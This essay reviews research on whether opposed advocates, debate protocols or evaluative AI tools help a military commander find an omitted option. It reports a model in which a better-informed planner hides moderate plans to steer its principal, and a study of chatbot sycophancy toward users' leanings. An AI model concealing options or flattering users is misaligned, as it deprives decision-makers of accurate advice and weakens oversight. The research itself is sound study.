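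An unbiased agent is hard to motivate because the evidence it finds for different options can cancel out. Suppose that one neutral officer looks for evidence both for replacing the standing convoy plan with an air drop and for cancelling the delivery. If the officer finds strong evidence for each, the commander may keep the standing plan, as she would if the officer had not searched at all. Pay that depends on her decision would then be the same in both cases. Two partisans are easier to motivate, because one gets paid if she switches to the air drop and the other if she cancels, and each loses by failing to search.

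Whether such a partisan finds the truce depends on what they are paid for. If they are paid when the commander chooses an air drop, they will look for evidence about air drops. If they are paid whenever she abandons the convoy for something better, they have a reason to look further and may find the truce. The theory supports paying people to search for whatever moves the decision their way, which does not always lead them to search widely.

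Opposed advocates can also bring in more evidence simply because there are two of them. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a 1998 model by Hyun Song Shin in which two adversaries, each with an independent piece of verifiable evidence, always give the decision maker more information than seeing a single piece directly would. Shin's result is less reassuring when both advocates work from the same intelligence reports. Kartik and colleagues add that disclosure costs weaken arguments like Shin's for adversarial procedures.

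### Options the commander has never thought of

Most models of disclosure assume that the decision maker can list every possibility and is unsure only which one is true. A smaller literature studies unawareness, in which some possibility has never occurred to her. The case of the missing truce is much closer to unawareness.

*Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) considers a principal who delegates a choice to a better-informed agent. The agent first decides which options to tell her about. She then lists the options she permits, and the agent picks one after seeing the conditions. She cannot permit an option she is unaware of.

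A military example with invented numbers shows what the agent gains by hiding options. Resupply plans are ranked by how much force they use, from 0 for unarmed trucks to 100 for an assault along the whole road. The planner's preferred level of force is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, depending on conditions only the planner sees, and the commander always prefers 10 points less. If she knew every plan, she would let the planner choose any plan up to 80. She would set the limit there because, when the planner prefers more than 80, its preference averages 90 and hers averages 80.

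In Auster and Pavoni's model, the planner does best by hiding every plan between about 72 and 88. The commander must then either permit only plans up to 72 or also permit the plan at 88. Since 72 and 88 are equally far from the 80 she would have chosen, she is willing to permit 88. The planner loses little by giving up some moderate plans, and it gains a forceful plan that a fully informed commander would have ruled out. It hides more plans as its preferences move further from hers.

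The trick works only if the commander has never thought of the hidden plans. If she already knows of the plan at 80, the planner can do no better than reveal everything. If she can describe the moderate plans but doubts that they are feasible, she can put them all on the permitted list in case they are, which closes the gap. A commander who can permit a truce, if the planner can arrange one, is therefore in a much stronger position than one who has never thought of a truce.

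She can also invite the planner to propose new options after it has seen the conditions. Auster and Pavoni identify circumstances in which this always benefits her, provided the planner's initial disclosure stays the same. But the invitation gives the planner less reason to disclose options at the start, since it can save them for when they suit it.

Auster and Pavoni found some evidence of this behaviour in a survey of about 1,400 Italian retail investors, conducted for a companion paper. As the model predicts, less knowledgeable investors reported that advisers had offered them fewer products, and they perceived those products as more extreme. However, the data are self-reported, and an adviser might also shorten a list to avoid confusing a novice.

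Competition matters more when people are unaware of an issue than when they are only uncertain about it. Schipper and Woo (2019), in *Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning*, model election candidates whose voters do not think about every issue and do not know exactly where the candidates stand. If the candidates can send different messages to different voters, the election turns out as if every voter were aware of all the issues and fully informed. Competition is necessary to make voters aware of issues they had not considered, but not if they are only uncertain about the candidates' positions, for much the same reason that the commander needs no second adviser to learn about the ford.

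Rival candidates are a promising model for opposed advocates because one candidate's gain is the other's loss, at least when the majority winner takes everything. A lone commander also resembles a voter who gets a personal message. But the result fails if candidates cannot target their messages or if voters are poor at reasoning about politics. In the majority-rule version of the model, negative campaigning can restore the result in those cases, which suggests that an advocate should be free to attack the other side's proposal as well as promote its own.

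*Unaware consumers and disclosure of deficiencies* (Schmitt and Bruckner, 2022) studies firms whose products have flaws that some consumers do not know can exist. More competition does not always give these firms more incentive to disclose the flaws. A firm that warns consumers about a flaw may draw attention to it in its own products, just as an air adviser may make its own aircraft unnecessary by raising the possibility of negotiating with the armed groups.

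### How people respond to silence

A commander would need to be very suspicious to learn all that she could from silence, and people in experiments are not suspicious enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a simple game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers did not infer from silence that the information was unfavourable unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders withheld more when they expected to benefit more from silence.

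A commander gets no feedback when the missing item is an option. If the night convoy gets stuck at the ford, she finds out about the water, but if the daylight convoy arrives with a few losses, she doesn't find out that a truce would have avoided them. Experience may therefore teach her to distrust silence about flooded roads without making her more suspicious of short lists of options.

*Disclosure under Unawareness* (Li and Schipper, 2025) tested unawareness directly with a game between a seller and a buyer. The product has a quality of 2 or 3 and may also have a feature that affects how many units are worth buying. The seller earns $4 per unit sold, knows everything about the product, and may be vague but may not lie. The buyer knows from the start that the feature could exist in one treatment, but is unaware of that possibility in the other.

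The worst product for the seller has quality 2 and the feature. The buyer should buy one unit of it, for a payoff of 14. A buyer who knows about the feature can infer from the seller's silence that the product is the worst one, because a seller with a better product would have spoken up. A buyer who has never heard of the feature takes it for an ordinary product of quality 2, buys two units expecting a payoff of 16, and gets 8. The seller makes $8 instead of $4 by saying nothing.

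As the theory predicted, information unravelled significantly less often when buyers started out unaware. Many sellers naively mentioned the feature when silence would have earned them more, and the news confused buyers, so strategic silence did not explain the result. The sellers' candour is reassuring for a commander who worries about calculated omissions. But the buyers' confusion casts doubt on the other assumption behind the opposed-interests argument, that a judge can assess an unfamiliar option once somebody names it.

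## The argument for comparing options together instead of staging a contest

A commander who has just learned that a truce is an option has to work out who must agree to it, what could break it and how it compares with the convoys. An advocate rewarded for winning has little reason to give her balanced help. The third view of the remedy is that she needs evidence for and against every option, including any she adds herself, and that advisers who share her aims will supply it better than competing advocates.

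An adviser that shared the commander's aims would avoid several problems that a contest creates. If it wants the best outcome for the outpost, it will name the truce even if she is likely to underrate it, and will offer the evidence that might change her mind. If it thinks of the truce halfway through the discussion, it can add it without losing anything. One informed adviser is also enough, whichever listed plan the commander favours, because it benefits from any outcome that benefits her.

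The argument's weak point is its premise that the AI system shares its user's aims. Developers cannot take this for granted, which is why some of them turned to debate, and a commander has no easy way to check it.

### Evaluative AI

Miller introduces the idea with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you which decision is right, even when unsure, and explains why. Prudence asks what you propose, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller surveyed the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

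In his view, most decision-support tools resemble Bluster, including those that explain their recommendations. The explanations support the recommended option and count against the others. If a tool recommends the daylight convoy and the commander asks about the air drop, she learns why the air drop is worse, but not what might make it a good plan.

Miller calls his alternative "evaluative AI". It works roughly like this:

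1. The tool may narrow a long list to the plausible options, but it does not have to recommend one. In his example of diagnosing a skin lesion, it highlights three of seven possible diagnoses.
2. The user chooses which option to examine.
3. The tool presents evidence for and against that option, however likely or unlikely it rates the option.
4. The tool can also explain the trade-offs between any options the user wants to compare.
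5. The user decides, drawing on knowledge that the tool lacks.

A commander who proposes a truce might therefore learn that market traders pass the outpost unharmed every week, and also that one armed group has a new leader who opposes truces. The tool would not steer her back to a convoy, but it needs some way to represent her proposal. The skin tool has no evidence about diagnoses beyond its seven, and a planning system that covers only vehicles, routes and aircraft would similarly have little information about a truce.

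The design follows research on how experts decide. People tend to narrow the options by intuition and then look for evidence on each one that remains. In a 2003 study by Jenny Rudolph that Miller cites, trainee anaesthetists who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Miller recommends evaluative AI only for decisions that are fairly important, infrequent and not too urgent. He concedes that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too.

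Experiments have had mixed results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong on half the houses. Participants who saw its prediction and the evidence for it agreed with 74% of its errors. Participants who saw evidence on all three price bands but no prediction chose the same wrong answer 53% of the time, and their judgements were somewhat better overall. They also disagreed with more of the model's correct answers (24% against 18%). In a follow-up, the evidence on one house pointed to the wrong price band and everyone who saw evidence on all three bands chose it, so presenting evidence on every option doesn't protect people when that evidence is misleading.

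In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) found no significant improvement among 375 people who estimated whether strangers earned more than the median income. Users of the evaluative version had to click to see the evidence for and against, and only 62.6% did so in every round.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, also found no gain in accuracy. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of words contained a particular theme, and some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Recommendations led people to accept a theme on less evidence, while those who explored the evidence without a recommendation required about as much as people with no AI. Exploring the evidence also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a recommendation alone. If the result carries over to military planning, a recommendation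 could make a commander more likely to approve a weak plan even if her overall error rate stays the same.

### Collaborative disagreement resolution

Evaluative AI needs only one tool. Jiang and colleagues instead use two AI advisers who disagree, and borrow from mediation, in which a third party helps people settle a dispute themselves. Their protocol has five steps:

1. Two AI models answer a question independently and give their reasons.
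2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, a specific premise, inference or smaller question behind their disagreement.
3. Each reconsiders its confidence, then keeps its own answer or adopts the other's.
4. Each writes a new argument. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the models agree or have taken five turns.
5. A weaker model, acting as judge, reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

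If one adviser favoured the daylight convoy and the other the air drop, their disagreement might depend on whether the armed groups have anti-aircraft weapons. The advisers would then concentrate on the evidence about that.

Jiang and colleagues compared this with a debate in which each model had to defend its first answer throughout. They used 620 very difficult multiple-choice questions, mostly at graduate level, on which the two models had disagreed and one had been right. The table shows averages across two pairs of advisers, two weak judges and three sets of questions.

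| How the answer was reached | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after separate arguments from each adviser | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser alone | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. With debate, the judges were about as accurate as a coin toss between the two answers. Still, anyone who knew which adviser was stronger could have done slightly better by taking its first answer. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on questions chosen so that each adviser's first answer was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution then averaged about 59% across the 12 combinations and debate about 42%, so the advantage did not come only from deferring to the stronger adviser.

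They also prove that collaboration beats debate when the judge is weak enough and the advisers' confidence is a good guide to whether they are right. A very weak judge can only guess between two fixed answers, while well-calibrated advisers will usually settle on the correct one. But the proof guarantees that the advisers will settle on the correct answer more than half the time only if their calibration error is below 1/16. Every error reported for the four models was above that, so the case for the protocol depends on the experiment.

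The judge had very little effect on these results. When the advisers agreed, it accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The advisers agreed at least 96% of the time, so nearly all the errors were what Jiang and colleagues call "agreement traps", where both advisers settle on a wrong answer. In such cases, a commander in the judge's position would lose the warning that open disagreement provides.

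Several features of the experiment limit what it implies for a headquarters. The protocol assumes broadly honest advisers, so it does not help against a planning system that deliberately slants its advice. Jiang and colleagues tested stronger judges with only one pair of advisers, and there the protocol's advantage over debate disappeared. A commander may likewise be a stronger judge, since she may understand arguments about convoys much better than a small language model understands graduate physics. Her problem is often that she lacks facts her advisers have, and most of debate's positive results come from experiments with that kind of gap. All the models in the experiment date from 2025 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones.

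The third step is the main limitation for finding missing options, because an adviser can keep its answer or adopt the other's but cannot propose a new one. If the two advisers begin with a convoy and an air drop, they will never propose a truce, however well they reason. A version for commanders would have to let either adviser add an option at any turn.

### Advice on treating sepsis

A study of physicians suggests that offering several options can be less helpful than making one recommendation. Physicians who treat sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, must decide how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians written descriptions of four to six complex cases. For each patient,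 the physicians chose among 14 to 16 treatment plans that a panel of five experts had rated.

The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three types of AI advice. The first was a single recommended treatment. The second was a list of two or three options to consider, the ones with the lowest predicted risk of death. The third was a list of one to three options to avoid, the ones with the highest predicted risk. Every physician also decided one case without advice.

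| Type of advice | Physicians chose a top-rated plan | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | – |

Physicians who saw a recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. No type of advice led to significantly different results from no advice, although the recommendation came closest.

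The AI did worse than the physicians on these cases, but a single poor recommendation seems to have been a useful starting point. Many physicians changed it slightly, for example by keeping the same amount of fluid but making a different drug decision, and they chose a top-rated plan far more often than those who moved further from it. Physicians given several options were less discerning. They chose a listed plan 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for physicians without advice, and the increase was about the same whether the advice was good or poor. Miller hoped that offering several options would reduce this kind of over-reliance.

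Six of the 158 physicians who left comments also found the lists confusing, and five of those six had received options to consider. One wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." A debate gives the commander opposing recommendations by design, so the complaint applies to it at least as much. Another 23 physicians, who had received options to avoid, wanted the AI to tell them what to do instead.

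The study does not fully test evaluative AI, because no version let physicians propose a plan and then receive evidence for and against it. It also provides no evidence about omitted alternatives, since the physicians could see every treatment plan whatever the AI advised.

### Who makes sure the joint list is complete?

If a single system drafts the list, none of these methods ensures that it includes the truce. A second cooperative adviser does not help if it only examines the first one's draft. Miller says evaluative AI helps people find new options, but "by forcing the decision maker to do so". He also says a tool could suggest options the user had not considered, though his framework gives it no particular incentive to look for them.

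Supporters of joint comparison can reply that the commander would write down her own hypotheses before seeing the tool's list, so that the list could not narrow her thinking. One of Miller's proposals is similar. The tool waits while the user explores the options and chooses one, and it intervenes only if its assessment strongly contradicts that choice.

Some evidence suggests that seeing AI advice first narrows people's thinking. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) put 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator and told them that their destination, Hamburg, had closed. For some of the pilots, an AI tool recommended Hanover but did not account for other diverted flights filling the airport. Six of the eight pilots who saw only recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight who had a plain table of airports. The other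 two pilots in the recommendation group considered the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside to work out the problem themselves.

Pilots may also have overlooked the traffic more often when the tool highlighted possible problems at airports without recommending an airport. Four of eight did so, but the groups were too small to show a difference from the plain table. Some pilots suggested that the tool should hold back its recommendations until they had made their own decision. One compared this to good cockpit practice, where a captain avoids announcing a preference so that the first officer can speak freely.

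Kornowicz found a similar pattern when participants described how they had estimated people's incomes. Those without AI mentioned an average of 3.08 personal characteristics, compared with 1.59 for those with evaluative AI. Participants may have considered more than they wrote down, but the result suggests that even a tool that makes no recommendations can replace some of the user's own thinking.

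So it could matter whether the commander writes her list before she sees the tool's. If she writes hers first, and she and the tool each have an independent 30% chance of thinking of the truce, at least one of them will list it 51% of the time, as with two debaters. If seeing the tool's list first halves her chance to 15%, that falls to about 40%.

If the commander states her preference first, the tool may flatter her. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of economic decision. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had chatted than if they had not. A more flattering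 version of the chatbot weakened this effect but did not push people further apart than having no chat. A commander who states her preference first may therefore get slanted advice without becoming more attached to her original plan.

Building on the user's ideas may also produce fewer new ones. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compared an AI that gave feedback on users' reasoning with one that made direct suggestions. The feedback generally made people more reflective and improved their outcomes, but the suggestions took less effort to use and seemed to inspire new directions.

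The evidence therefore gives some support for having the commander think before she consults the tool, but it does not show that she will think of options the tool left out. The pilots had overlooked a fact about an airport that was already listed, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants chose within limits that the researchers had set. A commander who has never thought of a truce cannot enter it as an option.

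Advisers who share the decision-maker's aims have every reason to report a truce once they know of one, but someone still has to search for it. If searching takes effort, each adviser can leave the work to the other and still share in the gain.

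## Evidence from people: do opposing advocates bring out what was left out?

The staff of a headquarters can together know all the facts that point to an option without any of them having thought of it. In the resupply example, an intelligence officer might know that market traders drive past the outpost unharmed, a liaison officer might remember that the armed groups kept a truce last spring, and a transport officer might have enough ordinary trucks for one day. None of these facts suggests a truce by itself, so somebody has to put them together.

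Researchers in psychology, management and law have run experiments on whether disagreement helps people bring out what was left out. Some counted the facts people raised, and others scored the final choice. Neither measure shows directly whether anyone thought of an option that was not on the list.

### Why groups miss what only one member knows

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), 228 American students worked in groups of four to choose a student body president from three fictional candidates. Candidate A had the best profile, with eight attractive attributes to B's and C's four each, and no more unattractive ones than either. In some groups, every member read the full profiles. In the others, each member read about all four of A's drawbacks but only two of his eight strengths, a different two for each member. Together, the members of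 these groups had A's full profile, but individually most of them preferred another candidate.

Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because members can see the best option only by pooling facts that each of them holds alone. A was chosen by 83% of the groups in which everyone had read everything, but by 18% of the groups with divided information. Discussion did not correct the mistake, and where the divided facts all leaned towards B, members' support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it.

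Chance is part of the explanation. Suppose each of four people has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know will come up 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴), compared with 40% for a fact that only one of them knows. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. In a hidden profile, both effects work against the best option, because few people know the facts in its favour and nobody already prefers it.

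The students' memories fit this account. After the discussion, members of the groups with divided information remembered more of the winner's strengths than before, although most had already read about those strengths. They did not remember significantly more of his weaknesses, which other members could have told them about.

Stasser and Titus measured choices and recall, and their students had an easier task than a commander's staff. Every student had a sheet listing A's name and some of his attributes, whereas an officer who knows about the market traders has not been given a truce as an option to connect that fact to. Even with the names supplied, of the 40 groups in which at least one candidate was nobody's first choice before the discussion, only one chose such a candidate.

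*Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2006) lists remedies that failed or mostly failed to make groups discuss more of what only one member knew. Experimenters had told groups to collect all the facts before stating preferences, made them confer by computer, held them accountable for the decision, and warned them that their information differed. Telling members where to look for the unshared facts did help, but in practice hardly anyone knows that beforehand.

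### Disagreement between people who are all wrong

Disagreement did not make groups more likely to choose A in Stasser and Titus's experiment, though they had expected it to. In one version, they gave half of each group facts that favoured B and the other half facts that favoured C. These groups chose A 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups whose facts all favoured B, and the difference was not statistically significant.

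Giving people different facts does not reliably make them disagree, because they do not always draw the intended conclusion. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, instead asked people which option they preferred and then formed groups of three based on their answers. The groups had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and the others had four strengths and six weaknesses each. Each participant saw only some of this information, which made the three weaker candidates look better than the best one.

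| Members' preferences before the discussion | Share of facts about the best candidate that the group mentioned | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All favoured the same weaker candidate | 46% | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, but nobody favoured the best candidate | 58% | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one member favoured the best candidate | 77% | 26 of 42 (62%) |

All 19 groups that had the complete information from the start chose correctly.

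The middle row gives the most reason to hope that a debate between a convoy adviser and an air adviser will bring up the option of a truce. In those 46 groups, everybody began by favouring a wrong candidate, yet about a quarter of the groups ended with the right one. The disagreement seems to have helped by keeping people talking. In both kinds of group that disagreed, taken together, discussions lasted about 26 minutes and covered 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% in groups that agreed. Four of the groups that agreed never mentioned a fact about the best candidate, and in one of those four, members shared only their preferences and no facts.

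The difference between 46% and 58% in the table is not quite statistically significant. It becomes significant when Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also count how often groups repeated the facts, and this combined measure accounts for nearly all of disagreement's effect on the choice.

But every group had the best candidate's name, and each member knew three good things about that person. The researchers had also told the groups that one candidate was clearly the best on the full information, and that their task was to find out which. A commander isn't told that her list includes the best option. If nobody has named the truce, the convoy and air advisers can talk for another ten minutes and cover many more facts about roads and aircraft without coming any closer to considering a truce.

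In the last row, having one person who favoured the best candidate raised the success rate from 26% to 62%, and again the groups talked more about that candidate. The researchers could not choose who would favour the best candidate and had to build these groups around people who already did, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the result suggests that a headquarters gains more from one officer who would propose a truce than from a livelier argument among officers who would not.

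### Advocates who argue because they are told to

The members of the pilot-selection groups disagreed because they really preferred different candidates. An AI opponent assigned to argue against the planning system is more like a person who has been told which side to take.

Greitemeyer and colleagues tested assigned advocacy on hidden profiles. They put 84 students in Munich into 28 groups of three and gave each group four decisions: which flat to rent, which premises to choose for a sports shop, which manager to hire and which professor to appoint. Each decision had three options and 45 facts. The first three were hidden profiles. In the fourth, whichever case it was, everyone's facts already pointed to the best option. Half the groups discussed the options freely. The other half followed an advocacy procedure:

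1. For three minutes, each member argued for a different option and against the other two, regardless of their own opinion.
2. The members swapped options and argued for another three minutes.
3. They swapped once more, so that everyone had argued for everything.
4. They then had four minutes to discuss freely and decide.

Swapping sides solved a problem that affects any contest where sides are assigned. If only one member knows about a flaw in an option, and that member has to defend the option throughout, the group will never hear about the flaw. AI debaters that always defend the same side will have the same problem whenever one knows something the other does not.

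The advocacy groups mentioned 44% of the facts that only one member knew, against 38% in free discussion, and 76% of the facts that everyone knew, against 69%. They talked for longer, but they also mentioned more facts per minute. Only the advocacy groups improved with practice. In the first decision they mentioned 37% of the facts that only one member knew, and in the fourth they mentioned 49%, so about half still went unmentioned.

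The additional facts did not significantly improve the decisions. Across both kinds of group, only 7% of the choices in the hidden profiles were correct, whereas random choices would have been right a third of the time. No group found the best option unless at least one member had favoured it before the discussion. With 14 groups of each kind, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized improvement, so a modest benefit remains possible. The procedure did no visible damage, since 89% of all groups chose correctly in the fourth decision, where the facts everyone had were a good guide.

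Greitemeyer and colleagues traced the failure to opinions people had formed before the discussion. In 74 of the 81 hidden-profile decisions in which most group members began with the same favourite, the group chose it. They cite an earlier experiment by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt in which people read the record of an invented discussion that included every relevant fact. Most of those who had already formed a preference from partial information kept it, and they judged the facts supporting it more credible and more important. Most of those with no earlier preference chose correctly.

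*Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found a closer link between the facts groups discussed and the choices they made. Groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, and the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. According to Greitemeyer and colleagues, the members began with equal amounts of evidence for each professor, so they had no strong favourite to defend.

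In all these groups, the people who argued also made the decision. Debate gives the decision to a separate judge, who could make better use of new facts if she has not yet made up her mind. A commander who has already read a planning system's recommendation may use new facts no better than the Munich students did.

Real disagreement also did more than assigned disagreement to keep groups from seeking out information that supported what they already believed. *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared the two directly among 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, again in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the start, and others contained a minority with a different preference. Some groups of each kind also had a devil's advocate, a member assigned to argue against the group's favourite.

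That experiment measured the search for facts about known alternatives, so it does not show that a dissenter will come up with new alternatives. It does raise a doubt about telling an AI model to object to whatever the planning system proposes. A second system that works out its own plan before seeing the first system's may be closer to a real dissenter. But the researchers found that people's confidence played an important part in the effect, and a machine's disagreement may not reduce a commander's confidence in her plan the way a colleague's would.

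### A counter-plan adds an option and a critique may not

The hidden-profile experiments gave every group a fixed list. Management researchers have studied more open problems, such as what strategy a company should follow, and have tested two ways of building opposition into the decision. In devil's advocacy, somebody attacks the proposed plan. In dialectical inquiry, somebody also has to produce a full counter-plan, typically like this:

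1. List the assumptions on which the proposed plan depends.
2. Replace the most important ones with plausible opposites.
3. Write the plan that would make sense if the opposites were true.
4. Argue for the two plans in front of the people who have to decide.

According to the management researcher Richard Cosier, a fundamental difference between dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy is that only dialectical inquiry requires somebody to specify an alternative course of action.

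The difference is large when an option is missing. Suppose the planning system recommends the daylight convoy, worth 60 points. A devil's advocate might talk the commander out of it by truthfully describing how dangerous the road is. The best plan left on her list is the air drop, worth 55. The advocate's success leaves her with a worse plan, because the role didn't require the advocate to propose a replacement.

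A counter-planner would start from the assumptions behind the convoy plan. One is that the armed groups will attack any delivery they can reach. Reversing it means assuming they would let a delivery through on agreed terms, which leads to a truce, worth 80. Another assumption is that escorts are available, and reversing that one leads to an air drop, which the commander already has on her list. So dialectical inquiry guarantees her a second plan, but whether that plan is new depends on which assumption the counter-planner reverses.

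Both methods have a good record on decision quality. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise past research as showing that both improve group performance over "expert-based" approaches without conflict. Schwenk (1984), in *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media*, describes the expert approach as basing decisions on preliminary analyses and proposals from staff experts. A commander with a single planning system is in a very similar position.

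*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared the two methods with ordinary consensus, where a group talks until it agrees. Groups that used either form of opposition made significantly better recommendations than their members had made on average, and identified better assumptions, while consensus groups did not. The finding about assumptions is promising because a group that notices it has taken the armed groups' hostility for granted is closer to considering a truce.

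These open-ended tasks come closer to the problem of the omitted alternative than the hidden profiles do, because people could invent new options. In Schwenk's experiment, for example, participants read a case about a company and wrote alternative strategies as well as recommendations. But a quality score can't be used to tell whether a group thought of a new strategy, improved the one it had, or chose better between two familiar ones. Only the first kind of improvement would add a missing option such as the truce.

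The early research also did not settle which method is better. Schwenk describes previous results on the two as conflicting. Cosier reports that some studies favoured devil's advocacy, and thinks managers might get the benefits of examining their assumptions without having to specify a counter-plan. That may be true when the list already includes the good options, but if one is missing, the counter-plan is the part of the method most likely to supply it.

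Greitemeyer and colleagues raise another objection to this literature. Experimenters usually gave every member of a strategy group the same information, so the opposition may have helped each person make better use of what they had already read without helping the group pool what different people knew. This is a serious limitation for anyone designing a committee, but less so for a lone commander, who would be glad to make better use of her own information. Greitemeyer and colleagues add that earlier studies had found similar benefits for individuals who read a written critique or two conflicting statements. The objection leaves open whether either method would get the intelligence officer, the liaison officer and the transport officer to put their three facts together.

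### How hard partisans search

The experiments so far gave participants the facts, but in courts and headquarters someone has to find them. Defenders of the adversarial trial, where each side's lawyer investigates and argues for a client, have long held that it uncovers more facts than a procedure in which the lawyers serve the court. Economic models of paid partisans support a similar conclusion.

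In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) tested the claim with 104 first-year law students. In the case, Adams had stabbed his friend Zemp with a piece of glass after Zemp knocked him down in a tavern, and the court had to decide whether this was justified self-defence. The students had five chances to buy facts with points they had reason to save. Each additional fact cost more than the last, as it tends to in a real investigation. The students then chose which facts to present.

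Half the students were partisans, who represented one of the two men and would earn more if he won. The others were neutral lawyers, who had instructions to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision and whose pay did not depend on the verdict. The researchers also controlled how favourable the evidence was. The table gives the average number of facts each student bought, combining those who faced a partisan with those who faced a neutral lawyer.

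| Share of the facts found that favoured the lawyer's side | Partisan lawyers | Neutral lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Partisans on the losing side searched harder than neutral lawyers. This difference, shown in the first row, is the only statistically significant one. Lind and colleagues explain that neutral lawyers could stop once they felt sure what had happened, while a partisan with a weak case needed many favourable facts to have any hope of winning.

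The harder search did not give the judge more facts. Pairs of lawyers presented 18 to 20 different facts on average under every arrangement, with no reliable differences. Partisan lawyers told the judge almost nothing that hurt their own side, which probably cancelled out their extra effort.

The balance of the evidence did change. When a quarter of the facts favoured one side, two neutral lawyers presented them in about that proportion, but two partisans raised the weaker side's share to 36%. This helps if the first facts found were unrepresentative, but if they were an accurate sample, it makes a weak case look stronger than it is. A commander who hears two partisans should therefore expect the poorer plan to sound better than it is.

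The results for mixed pairs are more relevant to adding an opponent to an existing planning system. When a partisan faced a neutral lawyer, the evidence always shifted towards the partisan's side. An even split became 60–40, and a split of 75–25 in the partisan's favour became 88–12. The neutral lawyer presented facts for both sides and the partisan for only one, so nobody offset the partisan's extra facts. If a planning system reports candidly on every plan and its new opponent is rewarded only for winning, the commander may get a more slanted picture than before. If the system already argues for its own recommendation, the same opponent would restore some balance.

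The experiment counted only facts that the researchers had written in advance about a question with two possible answers. Even a student who bought every fact could argue only for one of those two answers, so the researchers could not observe whether a losing advocate would look for an omitted alternative.

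## Can AI advocates find what the other side omitted?

AI advocates can reveal a missing option only if at least one of them has thought of it. This is true even when their interests are exactly opposed, and however much the contest rewards them for naming it.

Debate experiments often use one model for both sides, which gives the two advocates similar blind spots and makes it harder for either to find what the other omitted. An obvious remedy is to use a model from a different company for the opponent. Several recent studies suggest how much that would help, although most measured wrong answers rather than missing options.

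### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for shared companies. A headquarters that buys the two best systems may therefore get two with much the same weaknesses.

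Adding more models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A standard formula converts a panel of *k* judges, whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

independent votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

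With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. If the correlation stayed the same, adding more judges could not raise the equivalent above about 2.6 votes.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems, though that figure rests on only 17 problems. Every model failed on 7.9% of coding tasks and 12.7% of graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice answers. When the same science questions came with a list of answers, fewer of them defeated every model. AI advocates may therefore have trouble finding an omitted alternative, because they have no list that includes it.

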